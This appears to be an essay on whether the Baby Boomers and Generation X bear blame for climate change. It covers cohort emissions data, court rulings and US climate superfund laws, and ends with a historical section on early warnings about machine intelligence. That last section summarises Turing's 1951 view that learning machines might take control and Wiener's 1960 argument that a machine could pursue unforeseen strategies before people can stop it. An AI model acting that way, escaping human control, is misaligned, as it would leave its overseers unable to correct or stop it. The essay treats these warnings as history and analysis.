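In March 2019, school students in many countries joined a climate strike modelled on the protest that the Swedish activist Greta Thunberg had begun the previous August. Unlike people who will live two thousand years from now, these students could complain to people alive today. Ritchie, in *How big is the generational divide on climate change?* (2025), mentions a placard often seen at youth protests that reads "You'll die of old age, I'll die of climate change". The placard is aimed at old people, an age group that the person carrying it will probably join, but much of the argument since 2019 has been about two birth cohorts, the Baby Boomers (born 1946 to 1964) and Generation X (born 1965 to 1980).

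### Knowledge and the chance to act

The clearest version of the charge is in OnlySky's *The unforgiven generations*, a January 2025 essay by a member of one of the accused cohorts. It argues that a generation is to blame only if it knew about the danger and had the chance to prevent it. In the writer's account, people before 1979 could have prevented it but didn't know about it, because the science appeared mostly in journals with tiny print runs. Generation Z (born 1997 to 2012) and later cohorts know about the danger but can no longer prevent it. The writer therefore blames the Boomers and Generation X, who knew about it while they still had the chance to prevent it.

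Knowledge and control are ordinary conditions for blame, and asking when large numbers of people met them is reasonable. The essay's details are less reliable. The writer chose 1979 because the World Climate Conference was held in Geneva that year, and claims that by most estimates people then had about 45 years to act, so their time ran out at the end of 2024. The writer also says that yearly emissions nearly doubled over that period, from 19.5 to 37 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, which is about right. Some 70 per cent of all fossil emissions so far came after 1979, so the charge covers most of the problem.

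The 45-year figure is harder to defend. The writer cites no estimate for it, the experts of 1979 had not agreed on a deadline, and some harm could still be prevented after 2024. An early deadline also excuses young people too easily, because they would have no duty to try to stop climate change if it were already too late. In a 2025 Ipsos poll of Americans that Ritchie describes, 39 per cent of the youngest adults said it was.

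The writer also overstates the Boomers' ages, placing them in their twenties and thirties in 1979, when they turned 15 to 33. The oldest of Generation X turned 14 that year, and the youngest had not been born. In 1990, the date most philosophers use, the Boomers turned 26 to 44 and Generation X 10 to 25. Millennials (born 1981 to 1996) appear in neither of the essay's lists, although the oldest had been adults for 25 years by 2024.

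The two conditions work better if we apply them to individuals. For each person, we can count the years in which they were an adult, could have known of the danger and could still have helped to prevent it:

years = (year of death, or 2024 if earlier) − (year they turned 18, or the knowledge date if later)

Someone born in 1964 turned 18 in 1982, after a knowledge date of 1979, so the answer is 2024 − 1982 = 42 years. The table is based on the essay's closing date of 2024 and the assumption that the person born in 1925 died at 80.

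| Born | Age in 1979 | Age in 1990 | Years counted from 1979 | Years counted from 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1925 | 54 | 65 | 26 | 15 |
| 1946 | 33 | 44 | 45 | 34 |
| 1964 | 15 | 26 | 42 | 34 |
| 1980 | unborn | 10 | 26 | 26 |
| 1985 | unborn | 5 | 21 | 21 |
| 1997 | unborn | unborn | 9 | 9 |

Boomers have the most years whether the count starts in 1979 or 1990, which supports the essay. But the totals fall gradually from one cohort to the next, with no clear cutoff between guilty and innocent cohorts. If the count starts in 1979, someone born in 1925 has as many years as someone born in 1980, and a Millennial born in 1985 has only five fewer. Starting in 1990 instead removes 11 years from the oldest Boomers' totals and none from those of anyone born after 1971.

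### Voters, consumers and officeholders

The table treats all adult years alike, but a year as energy minister gives someone far more control than a year as a voter. The International Energy Agency's commentary *What would net zero by 2050 mean for the emissions footprints* (2022) gives the average age of cabinet members in rich countries as 53 and that of chief executives of the 500 largest American companies as 60. If those averages were similar in the past, the typical minister in 1979 was born in 1926 and the typical chief executive in 1919. For 1990, the birth years are 1937 and 1930. Jimmy Carter and George H. W. Bush, the American presidents of 1979 and 1990, were both born in 1924. The people who held most of the power when inaction first became hard to excuse were therefore older than the Boomers, and most are now dead.

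On the same assumption, the typical minister was a Boomer from about 1999 to 2017, and the typical chief executive from about 2006 to 2024. About a third of the fossil emissions since 1979 came before the end of 2000, as did about a fifth of those since 1990. Judged by who held office, the cohorts before the Boomers therefore bear a large part of the blame if the count starts in 1979 and a smaller part if it starts in 1990. They also approved power stations that ran for decades after they retired.

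The charge fits the United States better than most countries, because Boomers have been in charge there for so long that they have fewer people to share the blame with. The political scientist Kevin Munger, in a comment reprinted in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Boomers*, notes that Boomers have served far more terms in Congress than any other generation. They have also held the presidency for all but four years since January 1993. Another reader quotes an email from the investor Peter Thiel about the presidents of 67 leading research universities. Their median age was 52 in 1990 and 65 about thirty years later, when 62 of the 67 were Boomers.

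Voters had much less control. In the United States, all Boomers except those born in the cohort's last three years could vote in 1979, and all could in 1990, but they were not a majority of adults in either year. Very few ballots in 1979 offered a choice about carbon dioxide. For ordinary voters, 1988 or 1990 is a fairer date for responsibility to begin. Boomers were the largest cohort of voters for about three decades from then on, and they could have demanded more than they did.

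Consumers are a third case, since people burn fuel whether or not they vote. They choose their cars and holidays, but not how the local power company makes electricity. For them, the question is whether some cohorts emitted more than others.

### What the emissions data can show

In 2022, Heran Zheng, Edgar Hertwich and others published a study of household carbon footprints in 32 developed countries. They found that the share of emissions from people aged 60 and over rose from 25 per cent in 2005 to 33 per cent in 2015. Norwegian SciTech News reported that yearly emissions per person fell by 3.7 tonnes among the under-30s but by only 1.5 tonnes among the over-60s.

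EcoWatch's *Boomers Account for Nearly a Third of Greenhouse Gas Emissions, Study Finds* wrongly presented this as a finding about a birth cohort. In 2015 the Boomers turned 51 to 69, so nearly half of them were too young for the oldest group, which also included everyone born before 1946. In 2005 that group contained no Boomers. Its total emissions hardly changed over the decade, but its share rose because younger groups cut their emissions while the number of older households grew by a third.

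Hertwich suggested that birth year mattered, telling reporters that people who had lived through the Second World War were careful with resources and that "the 'new elderly' are different". Testing this requires separating three effects. An age effect comes with being a certain age, as when retired people heat their homes all day. A period effect changes everyone's emissions at once, as when a country closes its coal plants. A cohort effect stays with people born at a certain time throughout their lives, as when those who grew up with rationing stay careful about turning off lights.

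Separating them is difficult because any two of the three dates fix the other one: birth year equals calendar year minus age. Suppose a researcher has found an age, a period and a cohort effect that fit the data. Adding any amount *k* per year of age, subtracting *k* per calendar year and adding *k* per birth year gives another set that fits exactly as well. For someone aged 60 in 2015 and born in 1955, the changes cancel:

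60*k* − 2015*k* + 1955*k* = 0

The same happens for everybody else, so the data fit infinitely many answers, and researchers have to add an assumption to choose among them.

Chancel (2013), in *Are younger generations higher carbon emitters than their elders?*, used a statistical method called the intrinsic estimator to separate the effects of age, period and birth cohort. He used French and American household budget surveys from about 1980 to 2000, and counted only direct emissions from fuel, electricity and travel. Allowing for age and period, he found that French people born between 1935 and 1955 emitted more than those born before or after them. The effect was weaker in the United States. The French cohort had higher lifetime incomes than other cohorts and had bought homes when housing was cheap, which left more money for heating and driving. They may also have found it harder to change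 their habits. This is some evidence for a real cohort effect, but about half of these people were born before the baby boom, and the youngest Boomers are not among them.

Owen and Büchs (2024) found in *Examining changes in household carbon footprints across generations in the UK* that Generation X and Millennial households had smaller footprints than the generation before them at a similar stage of life. Cleaner energy was part of the reason. A Millennial who turned 35 in 2020 could boil a kettle with much lower carbon emissions than someone who turned 35 in 2003, without being any more careful.

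Emissions also vary with age. According to the Max Planck Society's *Individual CO2 emissions decline in old age*, Boomers were reaching 65, when emissions are among the highest of any age, and ageing should start to reduce total emissions only after 2030, when many Boomers will be over 80. Barrell, Kane and Yazici (2026) find that each dollar Americans spend causes more emissions as they get older, largely because they spend a greater share on energy. These findings are compatible, since very old people may spend less overall but still need to keep warm, which is hard to blame them for.

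Another approach adds up emissions over whole lifetimes. The IEA calculates that an average person born in the 1950s will have emitted 350 tonnes of carbon dioxide, ten times as much as one born in the 2020s. But this assumes that the world reaches net zero by 2050, so the low figure for today's babies reflects a goal rather than anything they have done. Hauer, Hardy and colleagues (2024), in *The birth cohorts most responsible for carbon emissions*, compared everyone born between 1850 and 2020 under different emissions scenarios. If future emissions are moderate, the cohorts born from 1970 to 1990 will have the highest lifetime emissions. If they are high, people born since 2000 will. Boomers do not rank highest in either case, but nobody can fairly be blamed yet for fuel they have not burned. Hadré, Küpper and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying generational and geographical inequality of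 climate change*, also ask whether people should answer for emissions from before they came of age. Under the two conditions they should not, because small children neither know about the climate nor control their household's emissions.

### Rich and poor members of one cohort

Critics of generational blame argue that differences in wealth and country within a cohort are larger than the differences between cohorts. A farmer born in Bangladesh in 1955, for example, is the same age as many American Boomers but has little else in common with their generation.

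In these estimates, emissions so far differ more by country and income than by age. In Western Europe, people over 60 in the 32-country study emitted an average of 12.4 tonnes each a year, and those under 30 emitted 10.8. Americans under 30 averaged 16.3 tonnes, more than Western Europeans over 60. The differences by income are larger still. Chancel cites estimates that the richest fifth of French households emit 22 tonnes a year and the poorest fifth 8.3. In the United States the figures are 73 and 23, so the poorest fifth of American households emit about as much as the richest fifth in France. These income comparisons cover households of every age, but nobody has suggested that income stops mattering among people born in the same year.

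Hadré and colleagues compare people born in the same year in different regions. For those born in 1960, lifetime emissions per person range from about 160 tonnes in developing Asia to about 1,040 in the former Soviet Union, although the two figures rest on different assumptions about the future. The IEA's tenfold gap between people born in the 1950s and those born in the 2020s is larger than this regional gap, but it will appear only if the world reaches net zero.

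The charge is much more plausible if narrowed to well-off Boomers in rich countries. But it then rests mostly on wealth and nationality, so it applies nearly as well to a rich American born in 1938 or 1975.

### Who will live with the heat

The critics' case is weaker on the question of who suffers. Grant, Vanderkelen and colleagues (2025), in *Global emergence of unprecedented lifetime exposure to climate extremes*, estimated how many extreme heatwaves people born between 1960 and 2020 will live through. They called a person's exposure unprecedented if it was higher than in 99.99 per cent of the lifetimes they simulated for the same place in a pre-industrial climate. In Brussels that threshold is six heatwaves. A person born there in 1960 can expect three in a lifetime, while a person born in 2020 can expect 11 if the world warms by 1.5°C by 2100, 18 at 2.5°C and 26 at 3.5°C.

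Worldwide, about 16 per cent of people born in 1960 will have unprecedented exposure to heatwaves, whatever happens to emissions. For those born in 2020, the share is 52 per cent if warming reaches 1.5°C and 92 per cent if it reaches 3.5°C. At 3.5°C, about 29 per cent of the 2020 cohort would have unprecedented exposure to crop failures and 14 per cent to river floods.

Exposure to unprecedented heat also varies with wealth. Under current policies, which lead to about 2.7°C of warming, 95 per cent of the most deprived fifth of the 2020 cohort would face such heat, compared with 78 per cent of the least deprived fifth. This 17-point gap is less than half the gap of at least 36 points between people born in 1960 and those born in 2020. Grant and colleagues measure exposure without counting adaptation, such as air conditioning, which better-off people can buy, so the difference in harm between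 rich and poor is probably wider than these figures suggest.

The figures support the placard's complaint that the people with the most power had the least to lose, though being safe from a danger does not make someone guilty of it. They also undermine the claim that it is too late to act. If warming stopped at 1.5°C instead of 2.7°C, 613 million people born between 2003 and 2020 would avoid unprecedented heat. The 1.5°C target now looks out of reach, but the number of people affected depends heavily on how far warming exceeds it.

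### What the old and the young believe

Old and young people mostly agree about climate change, which counts against the idea that Boomers blocked action because they didn't care about it. Ritchie reviewed several surveys and found the age gap in belief and concern "almost too small to matter". In Britain, Boomers are as likely as Millennials and Generation Z to say that climate change is happening, that humans cause it and that it is urgent. Young people report more fear, guilt and outrage, which may be why many people assume that the old are indifferent.

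The gap is wider in some countries. In 2018 the Pew Research Center asked people in 23 countries whether climate change was a major threat to their country, and found reliable differences by age in only four: Australia, France, the Philippines and the United States. The American gap is mainly among Republicans. *Younger Americans are less politically polarized than older Americans about climate policies* cites surveys from 2020 and 2021 in which younger Republicans supported climate policies more than older ones did, while Democrats of all ages supported them strongly. *Australian voters' attitudes to climate action and their social-political determinants* reports a 2019 survey in which 65 per cent of people aged 18 to 22 thought it extremely important to cut emissions, against about half of all respondents. Age was no longer a significant factor once the researchers controlled for party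 and other influences.

Most polls survey different people each time, so they cannot show whether anyone changed their mind. Milfont, Zubielevitch and colleagues (2021), in *Ten-year panel data confirm generation gap but climate beliefs increase*, followed 56,513 New Zealanders from 2009 to 2018. Participants came from twelve cohorts born between 1936 and 1995, and rated their agreement that climate change is real and that humans cause it. Older cohorts started with weaker belief, but belief rose at a similar rate in every cohort. The rise is largely a period effect, meaning that people of every age responded to the same news.

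These polls are all too recent to show what a 35-year-old manager thought about coal in 1985, when it mattered more. People who agree that a problem is urgent also may not be willing to pay to solve it. In the Ipsos poll, more than half of Americans aged 18 to 34 said that individual action makes no difference, compared with 19 per cent of those over 55.

### Scott Alexander's defence of the Boomers

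The American blogger Scott Alexander used evidence of this kind in *Against Against Boomers*, a post on Astral Codex Ten replying to what he saw as a fashion for hating Boomers. He notes that the left accuses them of failing on climate change, while the right accuses them of regulating everything for the sake of the environment and closing nuclear plants. He thinks the real differences between generations are "barely noticeable". He adds that because Boomers have run or shaped nearly every institution, blaming them is an easy way to hate everything.

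After many readers objected, Alexander distinguished three claims that critics of the Boomers often conflate: that Boomers had easier lives than later generations, that politics unfairly favours them, and that they are unusually selfish or short-sighted. His evidence about opinions is strongest against the third claim. On climate change, he writes, people are being asked to make sacrifices now to prevent a later disaster, and the old are almost as willing as the young.

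This does not fully answer the OnlySky essay. The essay's case requires only that Boomers had the knowledge and the chance to act and did too little, not that they were worse people than their parents or children. A driver who runs a red light is to blame even if most other drivers would have done the same. But the essay also shows a good deal of contempt for the cohort's character, which is unjustified given Alexander's evidence.

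Alexander also argues that people mostly share the information of their time. A reader had blamed Boomers for turning against nuclear power in their youth. Alexander replies that if people of every generation opposed it in 1970 and people of every generation favour it now, the fault may lie with the information easily available in 1970, and almost anybody alive then would have opposed it too.

How well the excuse "everyone thought so" works for climate change depends on the date. In 1970 a 24-year-old voter had very little chance of knowing that warming was a serious danger. By 1995 anyone who wanted to know could find out, despite the fuel companies' campaign. After that, someone who uses the excuse is describing a shared failure to act on available information.

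Alexander was uneasy about where his argument led. One reader had asked him to imagine an enslaved man being whipped. The reader argued that the man is not wrong to blame the person whipping him, even though the master may be no worse than any other and the deeper fault may lie with slavery itself. Alexander conceded that if Boomers are excused because their circumstances made them act as they did, the same is probably true of everyone, "including slaveowners and Nazis". He suspected that he was going easier on Boomers than he would on other groups, and left the question open.

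I think separating two excuses can ease the worry. "They could not have known" is a real excuse because it removes one of the two conditions for blame. "Anyone in their place would have done the same" removes neither condition, since a person can have every opportunity to act well and still do what most people do. It is a reason for the rest of us to be modest about our own virtue, and perhaps to be gentler with those who had little power, but it is a much weaker reason to be gentle with a minister or chief executive.

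Alexander also worries about the accusers. He observes that people who hate the Boomers for doing something often go on to do it themselves and say they are trapped in the world the Boomers made. Some of them are trapped, such as tenants who can't replace their landlord's gas boiler. But the oldest Millennials turned 45 in 2026, which is eight years from the average age of a cabinet minister, according to the IEA's figures.

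## Dates chosen by courts and legislatures, 2021 to 2026

A judge who orders someone to pay for climate change has to know which years count, even though blame may fade gradually from one cohort to the next. Between 2021 and 2026, the legislatures of two American states each chose a year, courts in Germany and Strasbourg ruled without choosing one, and the International Court of Justice in The Hague left the matter for a later case.

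### From a carbon budget to a constitutional right

In 2019 Germany passed a climate law requiring the country to cut greenhouse gas emissions to 55 per cent below their 1990 level by 2030. It set yearly limits up to 2030 but very little after that. Several groups brought complaints, including children, residents of the German coast, and people living in Bangladesh and Nepal. The case usually goes by the name of one complainant, the activist Luisa Neubauer. The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021) decided the case partly in their favour.

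The judges began with Article 20a of the German constitution, which obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life, partly for the sake of future generations. The legislature had already defined this duty for the climate by basing the 2019 law on the Paris Agreement's goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and preferably to 1.5°C. Because warming is roughly proportional to the total carbon dioxide emitted by people, a temperature limit implies a fixed emissions budget. The government's environmental advisory council had calculated Germany's share of the budget for a two-in-three chance of staying below 1.75°C. Based on Germany's 1.1 per cent of the world's population, that share was 6.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020 onwards.

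The 2019 law allowed about 7 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases up to 2030, of which about 88 per cent would be carbon dioxide:

allowed until 2030 = 7 × 0.88 ≈ 6.2 billion tonnes

left for all later years = 6.7 − 6.2 ≈ 0.5 billion tonnes

Germany emitted about 1.25 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases in 1990. After a 55 per cent cut, it would still emit about half a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2030, so the rest of the budget would last roughly one year.

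The court reasoned that the constitution protects driving a car, heating a house and running a factory as exercises of freedom. Once the carbon budget is gone, however, it will require the state to forbid most activities that emit carbon dioxide, so each tonne the law allows today takes away some freedom later. The judges called this an "advance interference-like effect" on the complainants' rights. Under German law, the state may interfere with a right only for a good reason and in proportion to it. The judges concluded that one generation may not use up much of the budget while bearing a small share of the effort to cut emissions, if that leaves the next with a drastic burden.

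The judges found a violation only in the lack of a plan for the years after 2030, and gave the legislature until the end of 2022 to make one. They let the limits up to 2030 stand because the remaining emissions budget was too uncertain. The IPCC had put the world's remaining budget for 1.5°C at 420 billion tonnes, but uncertainty about how the climate responds to emissions could move that figure by 400 billion tonnes in either direction. Buser (2021), in *Of Carbon Budgets, Factual Uncertainties, and Intergenerational Equity*, considers the court progressive in its findings on fairness between generations but rather limited in what it ordered.

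The court's reasoning avoids two philosophical problems. A complainant who was 15 in 2021 will be 25 in 2031, so the people whose rights the law violated already exist and the non-identity problem does not arise. Nobody had to prove what earlier governments knew. The court also held that producing only 2 per cent of the world's emissions did not excuse Germany, because cooperation depends on each state trusting the others to do their part.

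But the budget starts in 2020. It divides what was left that year equally among the world's people, regardless of who had used up the rest. If the same 1.1 per cent share had applied from the end of 1990, Germany could have emitted about 9 billion of the roughly 855 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide that the world emitted from fossil fuels between 1991 and 2019. Adding the 6.7 billion tonnes allowed from 2020 onwards gives a total of about 16 billion. Germany had already emitted more than 20 billion by the end of 2019, so it would have had no budget left. The court accepted that the budget could be divided in other ways and said that Article 20a does not specify which is fair. The complainants from Bangladesh and Nepal, who had most to gain from an earlier starting year, lost their case.

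The German parliament soon raised the target for 2030 to 65 per cent and brought the date for climate neutrality forward from 2050 to 2045. A later government reversed parts of the new law. Greenpeace, Germanwatch and 55,000 citizens, including Neubauer, then sued again, according to International IDEA's *Neubauer et al. v Germany (Federal Constitutional Court, 2021)*.

### Older women and later generations

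The complainants in the German case, some of them children, had argued mainly that the state was failing to protect their lives, health and property, but they won because their freedom would be limited in the future. In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled on a complaint from KlimaSeniorinnen, an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women, who argued that heatwaves threatened their health and that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change. The court held by sixteen votes to one that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life.

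The judges rejected the claims of four individual women, who had not shown that they were affected severely enough, but let the association sue. One of their reasons was "intergenerational burden-sharing". The convention protects people who are alive now, but later generations will suffer more from present failures and cannot vote on them. An association can represent interests that ordinary politics neglects. So a group with an average age of over 70 won partly because of an argument about much younger people, although much of the public debate sets old against young.

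Both courts required a plan. The European court said a state needs a date for reaching carbon neutrality, interim targets, and a carbon budget or something equivalent, and must start at once to avoid leaving later generations with a disproportionate burden. It treated Switzerland's lack of such a budget as part of the violation. Switzerland had also missed its own target for 2020. The German judges used a budget to test a law. Neither court asked when Switzerland or Germany first knew about climate change. The European court left Switzerland to choose its own measures, and within three months both chambers of the Swiss parliament had declared that the country was already doing enough.

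### What the International Court of Justice left open

In March 2023 the United Nations General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what states must do about climate change and what follows if they fail. The court's unanimous answer, in the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), is not binding, but other courts will probably rely on it.

The judges held that every state has a duty under customary law to prevent significant harm to the climate, whether or not it has signed a climate treaty. This is a duty of due diligence, so a state does not break it merely because harm occurs. The state must use all the means reasonably available to it, which includes taking account of scientific information, assessing risks, taking precautions where necessary and consulting other states. States with more money and expertise must do more. The standard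 for climate change is "stringent" because the risk is now beyond dispute.

This resembles the duty to inquire that some philosophers defend. A state that has to assess risks cannot excuse itself by saying it never looked. But the court did not say when the duty began, although it gave a history of international concern from 1968 to 2015, including the Geneva conference of 1979 and the Villach meeting of 1985. The United States and Germany had argued for late dates, and a campaign group has since disputed those dates in a study of government archives.

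The court said that a state is responsible for an act only if the rule it broke was already in force at the time, so the start date depends on the rule. For treaties, that date is easy to establish. The climate convention entered into force in 1994, the Kyoto Protocol in 2005 and the Paris Agreement in 2016. For customary law, a later court would have to decide when the rule emerged and when there was "sufficient scientific understanding" of climate change. The duty could begin only when both conditions were met.

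The choice could greatly change the share of emissions that counts. In 1949 the court held that a state must not let its territory be used to harm another. If that rule covered the atmosphere from the start, the date depends on the science, and 1979 is a reasonable answer, with about 70 per cent of fossil emissions coming later. But the court did not recognise a general duty to respect the environment beyond national borders until 1996. If the relevant rule is no older than that, what governments knew in 1979 has no legal effect, and only about half of fossil emissions would count. Even then, a state would be liable only for failing to take reasonable care, not for every tonne.

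Critics say that the court avoided the question of historical responsibility. The court noted that 58 per cent of human emissions up to 2019 came before 1990. (Fossil emissions alone, counted up to 2026, show the reverse, with 58 per cent after 1990, because forest clearance made up much of the early total.) It also said that a fair division of burdens should take account of states' past emissions, but it used this only to interpret their present duties. It declined to consider compensation for harm from acts that were lawful at the time, which excludes strict liability for innocent emissions, and it left the polluter pays principle out of its list of guiding principles. Judge Abdulqawi Yusuf objected in a separate opinion that his colleagues had treated the second question too abstractly. In his view, the General Assembly had asked about the states whose emissions had caused the harm, and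 the answer should have dealt with them.

The majority had a fair reason for caution. No state was on trial, and deciding what one government owes requires evidence about that government and a chance for it to reply. But that does not explain why the court set no date at all. It could have named a year after which no state could plead ignorance, without deciding whether any of them could have known earlier. 1990, when the IPCC published its first report, would have been an easy choice.

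### Sending the bill to oil companies

In 2024, Vermont and New York each passed a climate "superfund" act, named after a 1980 federal law that makes companies pay to clean up toxic waste. Vermont's covers emissions from 1995 to 2024, and New York's covers 2000 to 2024. Both apply to companies whose fossil fuels caused more than a billion tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions in those years, anywhere in the world. Sidley's *Federal Court Strikes Down New York's Climate Change Superfund Act* (2026) notes that the New York act counts a company's extraction and refining worldwide.

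The main reason legislators give for these laws is that somebody has to pay for stronger bridges and bigger storm drains. In Mother Jones' *Judges keep striking down climate laws. Some states are fighting back* (2026), Athena Hollins, who introduced a similar bill in Minnesota, says that "these costs are coming" and could reach 20 billion dollars in her state by 2040. The need for money doesn't explain why the count of what companies owe should start in 1995 or 2000. Supporters have defended those years by arguing that the danger was well established by then and that good records exist of what each company produced. Vermont's starting year, 1995, is also when the IPCC found a "discernible human influence" on the climate.

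What companies knew may have influenced the choice of year, but the state does not have to prove that they knew it. The New York legislature declared that companies must pay because the use of their products caused the pollution, and that no finding of wrongdoing is required. Vermont's act also imposes strict liability, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States of America v. State of Vermont*.

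In New York the total is fixed at 75 billion dollars over 25 years, and the liable companies divide it in proportion to their emissions. Suppose a company's fuel caused 15 billion tonnes of emissions between 2000 and 2024, and the fuel of all the liable companies together caused 500 billion. It would owe:

(15 ÷ 500) × 75 billion dollars = 2.25 billion dollars

Spread evenly, that is 90 million dollars a year. On these invented figures, the charge is 15 cents per tonne, or about a thirtieth of a cent per litre of petrol. That is small compared with the sales it is based on, but it comes from one state with about 20 million people, and other states could impose their own.

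The example also shows how much a company's bill depends on the cutoffs. A company responsible for 990 million tonnes pays nothing, while one responsible for 1,010 million pays about 150 million dollars. A company that sold huge amounts of coal in the 1980s and stopped in 1999 also pays nothing. New York's total is fixed, so an earlier starting year would only have moved part of the bill to companies that were larger in the past. Under Vermont's act, the total depends on how much the state treasurer finds that climate change has cost the state.

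### Two defeats in New York

The federal government, 22 other states and several industry groups challenged the New York act in court. On 31 August 2026 the federal judge Brenda Sannes ruled the act invalid because it conflicted with the Clean Air Act, the federal law on air pollution. New York had argued that it was only seeking compensation for past emissions, not regulating anyone's emissions. According to Mondaq's *U.S. District Court Strikes New York Climate Change Superfund Act* (2026), Sannes found "very little daylight" between this and a lawsuit by New York City that an appeal court had rejected in 2021. On 23 September another federal judge, P. Kevin Castel, reached the same result in a separate case and permanently barred New York from enforcing the act. Both judges also said that charging foreign companies would interfere with American foreign policy.

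The Legal 500's *New York Defendants To Appeal Decisions Striking Down New York’s Climate Change* (2026) reports that New York appealed in both cases on 23 October. Vermont's act faces similar challenges but remains in effect until a court rules on them, according to Mondaq's *Second Decision To Block New York Climate Change Superfund Act Issued* (2026).

Neither judge said that it was unfair to charge companies for what they did in 2000. The challengers had raised such objections, citing the constitutional guarantees of due process and fair compensation and the ban on excessive fines, but Judge Sannes did not need to decide them. She ruled against the New York act on the ground that only the federal government may make such a law. The federal government has chosen not to. In February 2026 its environmental agency withdrew its finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public. New York argued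 that this left room for the states. Judge Sannes disagreed, because the Clean Air Act gives the agency the decision even if it decides to do nothing.

A Colorado case may settle the matter. The city and county of Boulder sued ExxonMobil and Canada's Suncor in 2018, alleging that they had deceived the public about the dangers of their products. The Supreme Court heard arguments on 5 October 2026 about whether federal law blocks the suit. Aspen Public Radio's *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case* (2026) notes that a very broad ruling for the companies could damage more than two dozen similar suits and both superfund acts. Justice Samuel Alito is not taking part, and if the other eight justices split evenly, the Colorado ruling that allowed the suit will stand. A decision is unlikely before spring 2027.

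### Three legal designs

These cases suggest three ways to write a rule. A law can make people liable from the date they knew or should have known of the danger. It can make them liable without fault for everything after a set year. Or it can impose a continuing duty to act, which needs no past date. If a company's fuel caused 100 million tonnes of emissions every year from 1960 to 2024, and a court finds that the company should have known of the danger by the end of 1979, the company is liable for 4.5 billion tonnes. Under New York's rule, it is liable for 2.5 billion. A continuing duty doesn't make it liable for past emissions, but may force it to sell much less fuel from now on.

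Liability from a knowledge date comes closest to the ordinary idea of blame. It spares people who were excusably ignorant and reaches back furthest against those who were not. Boulder's suit is a version of this approach, since a company can deceive people about a danger only if it has some idea that the danger exists. The drawback is that knowledge is hard to prove. Each defendant has its own date, which may depend on memos in its own archive. After eight years, Boulder's suit has still not gone to trial. The test also has to cover what a company should have known, or companies would benefit from staying ignorant. Victims bear any damage from before the date unless someone else pays.

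Choosing a year lets officials calculate what each company owes from production records and a formula, and no company can escape by pleading ignorance. But the law then treats a firm that hid its research the same as one that never had any. It also applies retroactively. Selling oil in 2001 was legal, and companies cannot now reduce those sales. Much of the cost would fall on people who bought shares long after the sales took place.

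American courts have accepted some retroactive charges. In 1976 the Supreme Court upheld a law that made coal companies pay benefits to miners with black lung disease, including miners who had left the industry before the law existed. The court said it would hesitate to approve such a charge as a punishment, since the companies might not have known of the danger, but that it was reasonable to spread the cost to those who had profited from the miners' work. This reasoning is close to the beneficiary pays principle. But in 1998 the court ruled that a company that had stopped mining coal in 1965 did not have to pay for retired miners' health care under a 1992 law.

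Choosing a late starting year partly answers the fairness objection. By 2000 Exxon's scientists had been publishing forecasts of global warming for fifteen years, so the company cannot say that the harm was a surprise. It can still say that it did not foresee being charged for it, and a legislature can reasonably respond by keeping the charge modest and spreading it over many years, as New York did. The company's complaint would be much stronger if the charge reached back to 1950. However, a late starting year leaves out earlier emissions, and New York's act covers only about 43 per cent of all fossil emissions so far.

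The continuing duty in the German, European and international rulings binds everyone who can act, including governments that took office last year. It can also apply before any damage has occurred, which neither kind of liability can do. A court applying it does not have to judge people who have died or search their papers. But the duty offers nothing to people who have already lost their homes, and if it divides a budget starting from the present day, it leaves out whatever each country used before. Someone must also continue to check compliance, as the return of Neubauer and others to court suggests.

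A continuing duty can also provide a date for later claims. The International Court of Justice has told every state that it must take stringent care to protect the climate. A government that ignores this and faces a claim in 2045 might still dispute what its predecessors knew in 1979, but it could not say it was unaware of the duty after 23 July 2025.

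## Warnings about machine intelligence, 1951 to 2022

The record on advanced AI before 2023 consists mostly of arguments. In every decade from the 1950s, somebody described the danger of machines more intelligent than people, but for most of that time nobody had anything close to such a machine to examine. By contrast, a court asking what an oil company knew in 1979 can look up what scientists had measured and agreed on by then.

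Warnings about machine intelligence are older than the computer. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) starts a timeline of early arguments in 1863, when the English writer Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day rule the world and urged people to destroy them all. Butler knew only machines such as steam engines and clocks, so hardly anyone could have been expected to take his advice. Arguments that people knew about the risks early usually start from 1951.

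### Turing on the radio and Wiener in *Science*

*Can Digital Computers Think?* (Turing, 1951) was a BBC radio talk given that May by the British mathematician Alan Turing, who had worked out the basic theory of computers. He told listeners that a thinking machine might think better than they did. Even if people kept it subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, he said, they should feel greatly humbled. In *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, the computer scientist Wilks (2019) quotes Turing's remark that this "new danger" can give us anxiety, but omits his timescale. Turing thought the danger, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within a thousand years, and he called it "remote but not astronomically remote".

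Turing went further in another talk that year, for a discussion programme made in Manchester. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), he argued that machines able to learn would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. He did not explain why a machine in control would do harm. Anyone who missed the broadcast would have struggled to find the text, which a journal printed only after his death.

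Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), did offer an explanation in a lecture to American scientists in December 1959, which he published in the journal *Science* the following May. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) starts with a program that played checkers (draughts). The program reviewed its past games, changed how much weight it gave to each feature of a position, and after 10 to 20 hours could beat the man who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that a machine could find strategies its designer had not foreseen. Since machines also work faster than people, the designer might not understand what had gone wrong until it was too late to intervene.

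Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum production, whose unsold bottles bankrupt its owner before he learns that he should have stopped it. He also warned that a machine that learned nuclear strategy from war games might win on points while destroying the country it was defending. If people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, he wrote, they had better be sure they have given it "the purpose which we really desire".

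Some of these warnings reached the public. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a newspaper cutting headlined "Machines That Think Held Evil". In February 1964, U.S. News & World Report interviewed Wiener for *Machines Smarter Than Men?* He said there was definitely a danger of computers getting the upper hand, but blamed people's laziness and worship of gadgets. He said robots taking over the earth were science fiction, unless people decided to leave everything to "Tin Mike". Subscribers would have learned that a famous scientist was worried, chiefly about careless generals and managers.

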